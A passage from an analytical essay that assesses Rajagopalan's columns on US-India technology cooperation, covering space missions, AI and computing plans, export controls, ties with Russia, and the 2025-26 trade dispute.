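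Her December 2023 column, The Diplomat's *NASA Chief in India*, is about a visit by Bill Nelson, then the head of NASA. It gives dates for three missions:

| Mission | Date in the column | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Indian astronaut on the International Space Station | By the end of 2024 | Shubhanshu Shukla arrived on 26 June 2025 |
| NISAR, a joint radar satellite | First quarter of 2024 | India launched it on 30 July 2025 |
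| Gaganyaan, India's own crewed spacecraft | Early 2024 | No orbital flight by the end of 2025, even without a crew |

The first two dates came from officials, and such delays are common in spaceflight. NISAR was delayed partly because engineers had to send its large antenna reflector back to California for a protective coating. In December 2024 the White House still expected the satellite to launch in "early 2025" and the astronaut to be in orbit as soon as that spring.

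Rajagopalan's date for Gaganyaan was already wrong when she wrote it. She says that "India's first human space mission" was preparing to take off in early 2024, but the Indian government had confirmed in October 2023 that the crewed flight would be in 2025. She may have been thinking of an uncrewed test. By the end of 2025, the Indian space agency, ISRO, was aiming to fly a crew in 2027.

Shukla's flight was less a joint government mission than the announcements suggest. The American company Axiom Space organised it as a commercial mission in a SpaceX capsule, and India paid about ₹550 crore (about $65 million) for his place and the training. He had already trained in Russia as a Gaganyaan candidate. Still, the only Indian citizen to reach orbit before him, Rakesh Sharma, flew with the Soviet Union in 1984, so India's choice of partner had changed as much as Rajagopalan said.

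NISAR was the larger achievement. The satellite cost about $1.5 billion and carries one radar from each country. Together they map movement of the Earth's surface twice every 12 days, which helps scientists study earthquakes, ice sheets and sinking land. But the two agencies had agreed to build it in 2014, so it is not evidence that iCET worked. Rajagopalan acknowledged that the project was old but saw it as a demonstration of renewed cooperation.

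She concluded that there was "a near perfect alignment of the stars" for the two space agencies. The first Cold War had driven the Indian and American space programmes apart, she wrote, but the two countries seemed to be on the same side as another took shape. The events of 2025 were a good test of this. NISAR went into orbit on 30 July, the same day that Trump announced a 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods, and Shukla had flown safely only weeks before. Bharadwaj (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, noted that civil space cooperation had also survived the change from iCET to TRUST.

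So her judgment held up for the space agencies, even while the two governments were quarrelling about trade. This was not quite a full test, because by July 2025 both countries had already paid for the two missions and had nothing to gain by cancelling them. A new project that needed funding during the tariff dispute would have been better evidence.

The governments were also slow to reach agreements. In their June 2023 joint statement (reproduced in the Office of Space Commerce's *Joint Statement from the United States and India*), they promised a framework for human spaceflight by the end of that year but did not finish it until 2024.

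Less came of her hopes for business. India had only about 2 per cent of the world space market, and she thought that talks with American companies such as Boeing and Blue Origin would be "a game changer" for the private sector in both countries. A year later the White House was still "exploring" a programme to link space startups and reviewing its controls on exporting rocket technology. In December 2025 India's largest rocket did launch a communications satellite for the American company AST SpaceMobile. That was a useful sale for ISRO, but ISRO is a government agency, and Rajagopalan was hoping for partnerships between private companies.

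She was more cautious about Modi's plan for an Indian space station by 2035. She called it technologically and financially "daunting", but thought India could manage a small station with the right partners. Nelson had offered American help, though he had in mind a commercial station in 2040. India has since approved a first module for launch in 2028. Her caution seems wise given the delays to Gaganyaan.

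### AI, quantum technology and computing

Rajagopalan reports three plans for AI, quantum technology and computing. The US National Science Foundation would fund research with Indian agencies on AI, quantum technology and advanced wireless. A joint quantum mechanism would bring together officials, companies and universities. The US government would ask Congress to make it easier to export high-performance computers and their source code to India. She offers almost no analysis of these plans and doesn't discuss the risks of AI, what India would do with more computing power, or whether the two countries want the same rules for AI.

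The later record includes little joint research. In June 2023 the two governments announced a $2 million grant programme for joint work on AI and quantum technology, which is very little money for either field. In a 2025 assessment, Chaudhuri ranked both among iCET's weaker areas, which seems plausible.

In January 2025, a week after Sullivan's last visit to New Delhi, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, could import. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. In February 2026, as part of the interim trade agreement, the US and Indian governments said they would greatly increase trade in the processors that AI data centres use.

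Private companies have committed far more money than either government. In October 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for an AI data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, and in December Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure in India. Both want Indian customers and room for data centres, and they would probably have gone to India without iCET. But their plans depend on Washington continuing to let them send advanced chips there.

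## What obstacles does she see, and which does she leave out?

Rajagopalan writes mostly about two obstacles, India's ties to Russia and its reluctance to join anything like a military alliance. She mentions American export controls only briefly, and says almost nothing about taxes, import duties or the companies that own the technology. In 2023 she didn't foresee that Washington would become the less predictable partner, though by 2026 she took that risk seriously.

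### American export controls

In her iCET column in The Diplomat (February 2023), she mentions only one specific export-control measure, the plan to ask Congress to ease exports of high-performance computers. She doesn't explain what Congress would have to change. Because these computers have civilian uses, their export is normally regulated by the Commerce Department, which had already widened India's licensing exemptions in 2018.

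Jet engines are harder because they come under ITAR, which the State Department administers. If GE wants an Indian factory to make one of its fighter engines, the review goes roughly as follows:

1. GE asks the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls to approve a manufacturing licence agreement. The draft sets out which drawings and processes GE would hand over, who would receive them and where the Indian company could sell the engines.
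2. The directorate consults other officials. The Pentagon's technology security staff and the armed services consider how much damage a leak would do, and the State Department's regional experts consider the effect on foreign policy. Any of them can object or ask for conditions, such as leaving out a particular process.
3. The government notifies Congress, which it must do for the manufacture of major combat equipment abroad, whatever the deal is worth. In India's case, Congress then has 30 days to pass a resolution against the deal, which the president can veto. Senior members of the foreign affairs committees usually see the proposal beforehand and can hold it up for much longer.
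4. The State Department approves the agreement with conditions, and the companies sign it. The Indian company needs American permission again before it passes the engines or the know-how to anyone else.

Approval allows GE to share its technology but doesn't oblige it to, and the F414 talks dragged on long after Congress had cleared the proposal. Felter and Singh write in *US-India Defense Technology Cooperation*, a 2023 essay for the Hoover Institution, that Washington might stop a company from sharing technology but won't order one to share it. Russia, France, Israel and Britain have official policies for transferring arms technology, which makes it easier for them to offer it to India.

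Both men used to run South Asia policy at the Pentagon, and they wanted Congress to give India the same preferred treatment in arms exports as NATO members and a few other allies. For an engine deal, that would shorten the formal wait in Congress from 30 days to 15, which hardly matters when the talks take years. They also wanted senior officials to review every refusal to share technology with India. That would probably do more, because officials would find it harder to refuse out of habit.

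Rajagopalan's column also leaves out the Defence Technology and Trade Initiative (DTTI), the earlier attempt to deal with these problems. Ashton Carter, then the US deputy defence secretary, started it in 2012 to promote co-production and co-development. The first projects, announced in 2015, were small: a hand-launched drone, equipment for transport aircraft, a hybrid generator and protective suits. India was more interested in jet engines. In 2019 Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, said the two sides had failed to agree on engine technology that was both useful to India and exportable.

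DTTI achieved little partly because the Pentagon, which ran it, could not issue export licences. iCET was better placed, since White House staff could bring in the State and Commerce departments. USIP, a research institute funded by the US Congress, thought that INDUS-X, the programme for defence startups, had "finally institutionalized" the cooperation India had wanted for decades. That judgment was premature, because INDUS-X had existed for less than a year and did nothing about large projects like the engine.

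### Russia

Rajagopalan's fullest account of an obstacle dates from before iCET. *S-400s, CAATSA Complicate India-US Ties* (2021), her November column in The Diplomat, is about India's $5.43 billion purchase of five squadrons of S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia, the first of which were just arriving. CAATSA, a 2017 US law, threatens sanctions on countries that make large arms purchases from Russia. Washington had already used it against China and Turkey over the same missiles, and had also refused to sell Turkey the F-35 stealth fighter. A week before the column, the State Department said it had not yet decided what to do about India, according to Grevatt (2021).

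The S-400 matters for technology sharing as well as for sanctions. Its radar can record how nearby American aircraft appear, and Washington worries that the recordings could reach Russia. According to Rajagopalan, India replied that it had bought weapons from many countries over the decades and kept their secrets.

She expected the two governments to find a compromise, because sanctions would weaken a country that the United States wanted to be strong and might damage the Quad's credibility. Two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, had asked Biden for a waiver, and three Republicans had proposed making it harder to sanction any Quad member. She was right about the outcome. The Biden administration left office without sanctioning India, though it never issued a formal waiver. In February 2025 Trump raised the possibility of selling India the F-35, but India's government told parliament that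 August that no formal talks had followed.

Nearly two years later she returned to the subject in The Diplomat's *India’s Balancing Act Viewed Through Recent Military Exercises* (2023). On 25 September India began one exercise with the American army in Alaska and another, hosted by Russia, in Vladivostok. She found the Russian one "strange in many ways", mainly because Chinese soldiers took part while India and China were still in a standoff on their border. She says little about what Washington might think of it.

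Washington seems to have had little reason to worry, since India sent 350 soldiers to Alaska and 32 to Vladivostok. The Vladivostok exercise also belonged to a forum of Southeast Asian defence ministers and their partners, which includes the United States, so it is weak evidence of closeness to Moscow. Vostok 2022 is stronger evidence, because it was one of Russia's own exercises and India planned to send about 75 soldiers. Rajagopalan had pointed out in *India Sending Troops to Russian Vostok 2022 Exercise* that India was doing this while its ties with the United States and the Quad grew closer.

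### India's caution about alliances

A month after the iCET column, Rajagopalan wrote about the Quad in The Diplomat's *Hard Security Back in Focus at the Quad Foreign Ministers Meet* (March 2023). She argued that countries can easily form a group to work on vaccines or disaster relief, but that a group with security at its core is "not easy, especially for countries like India". The other three members already had security arrangements with one another. Australia and Japan are American allies, so India would have to change its habits much more than they would.

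She nevertheless saw a slight shift in India's position on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. India would not condemn the invasion, but it did sign a statement that nuclear threats were unacceptable and that states must respect each other's territory. She called this "probably not ideal" but still different from India's usual practice of asking both sides for restraint.

Her November 2023 column in The Diplomat, *India-US 2+2 Strategic Dialogue Keeps Indo-Pacific in Focus*, is about the annual meeting of the two countries' foreign and defence ministers. The joint statement did not name China, but India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, then told the press that the two countries agreed on "countering China's aggression". Rajagopalan thought he might have been blunter than he intended, but noted that nobody in the government corrected him.

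In 2023 she also worried that the wars in Gaza and Ukraine might distract Washington from Asia, though she was reassured that the ministers had met at all. She did not worry about American hostility, and the column mentions the coming US presidential election only to say that the war in Ukraine might outlast it.

India's caution affects some technology projects much more than others. Its refusal to choose sides makes it harder to share the most sensitive military technology, because sharing requires trust about where the technology will end up. A chip-packaging plant is less affected because it needs no promise about what India would do in a war. Felter and Singh accept that India will avoid any appearance of a formal alliance against China, but think the US and Indian militaries could still do far more together under existing agreements.

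### Taxes, duties and "iCET fatigue"

Felter and Singh are more worried than Rajagopalan. In their subtitle, they call defence technology cooperation "vital, not inevitable", and they thought that co-development and co-production were arguably stalling even as intelligence sharing grew. Some of the obstacles were in India, where the government had raised the limit on foreign ownership in defence manufacturing to 74 per cent but attracted fewer investors than it wanted. Companies faced unclear taxes, weak protection for their intellectual property, duties on imported parts and rules requiring them to use local ones. Rajagopalan's iCET column covers these problems only with a general phrase about "regulatory barriers", though they may matter more than China to a company deciding where to build a factory.

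Chaudhuri and Bhandari, in their October 2024 assessment for Carnegie India, found that some people in both countries spoke of "iCET fatigue" and that senior aides in Congress were asking what India was contributing. The governments had promised more than they had the staff and money to deliver. Lam Research, for example, offered to train 60,000 engineers but was expected to reach about 2,800 students in 2024. At that rate the training would take more than 20 years, though the company planned to expand it.

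Chaudhuri and Bhandari still thought iCET was working, because it forced officials to act. Their best example is Micron's chip-packaging plant. The company wanted an advance pricing agreement, which settles beforehand how India will tax dealings between parts of a multinational. Such agreements can take up to six years, but Micron got one in less than six months. India also extended its chip subsidies to packaging plants and exempted the industry from some import rules.

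The tax agreement shows that India can move quickly for a project the prime minister's office is watching. It is weaker evidence of how the next company will fare, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari themselves call the speed something of an anomaly. The exemptions are better evidence of reform because they apply to the whole industry.

On American export controls, they admit that they can't separate iCET's effect from that of two decades of earlier work. The clearest American step came after their paper, in January 2025, when the Commerce Department removed three Indian nuclear organisations from its Entity List, which restricts sales to named foreign bodies. This was a real concession, but it didn't affect fighter engines, which come under different rules.

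### The trade dispute of 2025 and 2026

The largest obstacle came from American trade policy. According to Chatham House's *Trump’s tariffs put strain on US–India ties, but relations will endure* (2025), a 25 per cent tariff took effect on 7 August 2025, after trade talks failed, and another 25 per cent was due on 27 August over Russian oil, bringing the total to 50 per cent. The two governments had already fallen out over the ceasefire that ended four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May. Trump claimed credit for it, while India insisted that no outsider had mediated. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the disagreement as a breach of trust.

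In 2021, Rajagopalan had discussed the possibility that the United States would punish India for buying from Russia, as it later did with the oil tariff. She thought Washington would hold back because it needed a strong India. She was right about the missiles and about Biden, but Trump still imposed the tariff.

The settlement was shaky. India was to suspend its purchases of Russian oil in return for the lower tariffs of February 2026. The American and Israeli attack on Iran that month disrupted oil shipments through the Gulf, and Washington allowed India to buy Russian oil stranded at sea. In September a new US law authorised tariffs of up to 100 per cent on the five largest buyers of Russian oil and gas, including India. The Lowy Institute's *Rubio’s visits are not enough to reset India–US relations*, which describes this sequence, concludes that the reversals did lasting damage.

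It would be unfair to blame Rajagopalan for missing all this in 2023, since few people expected such a tariff even when Modi and Trump announced TRUST. But the dispute had older causes. Raman (2026) argues in *The Partner System Repriced* that Trump's style of diplomacy combined with years of growing American frustration over trade, immigration and India's defence capabilities. Felter and Singh had warned in 2023 that doubts about either country's reliability could derail cooperation. Neither Rajagopalan's iCET column nor her November 2023 column mentions trade disputes, although India's sudden licensing rule for laptops had caused one that August.

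Analysts disagree about how much the dispute hurt technology cooperation. ORF America's *How to Rebuild the U.S.-India Relationship Through TRUST* says that the initiative "withered" within about six months, and that the State Department and the National Security Council had eliminated the technology offices responsible for it. Losing the council's office was serious because the programme depended on council staff to get other departments to act. CNAS, however, thought in March 2026 that the technology partnership was intact.

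They may be describing different things, since companies and space agencies could continue existing projects while the dialogue between governments faltered. Lalwani's *The U.S.-India Relationship Is Stronger Than It Looks* (2026) supports this reading. He found in October that trade talks had stalled but that work on defence industry, space and AI infrastructure was continuing. Trade between the two countries still grew by almost 12 per cent in 2025. He also noted that the Trump administration had begun a crackdown on Indian technology firms days before the White House team's planned visit to revive TRUST.

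### Her writing since 2024

Rajagopalan seems to have written nothing about TRUST or about how iCET ended, but two co-written articles show how her view of the wider relationship developed. In June 2025, before the August tariffs, Bassi and Rajagopalan called tariffs "an undoubted matter of contention" in *When its foreign ministers meet this week, let the Quad step up* (2025), but advised against dwelling on them. They wanted the Quad to compete openly with China's pursuit of technological superiority. They also wanted its defence ministers to meet before the leaders' meeting in Delhi, which was planned for 2025 but did not take place that year. Rajagopalan was now urging the Quad to become a security grouping, although she had explained in 2023 why such groupings were hard for India.

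The second article, *Why India Will Stick with America* (Rajagopalan and Rajagopalan, 2026), is a more substantial revision. She wrote it with the political scientist Rajesh Rajagopalan, and it appeared in June 2026. They argue that India will put up with Trump because it has "no other choice". China's economy is about five times the size of India's. Russia is weak and increasingly dependent on China, Europe is too far away, and Beijing shows little interest in a real settlement. Even if India joined forces with Japan and Australia, the three would spend about $190 billion a year on defence, compared with China's $336 billion.

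The iCET column described India as embracing the United States where it stood to gain, whereas in the 2026 article India is setting aside its pride because it has to. Rajagopalan and Rajagopalan write that this could change if American unreliability became permanent or if Washington made a deal with Beijing, though they think such a deal highly unlikely.

In 2023 she relayed the argument that the West must share defence technology so that India need not rely on Russia. The 2026 article instead says that India buys less from Russia mainly because Russia no longer has the advanced weapons India needs, with American pressure possibly playing a small part. If that is the main reason, India would be looking for other suppliers whatever Washington offered.

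"No other choice" is a good argument about military power but a weaker one about technology. France cannot balance China in Asia, but it can help India design a fighter engine, and Safran has offered to do so. The argument also weakens the case for Washington to share more, because if India will stay with the United States however badly it is treated, American officials have less reason to offer it their best technology.
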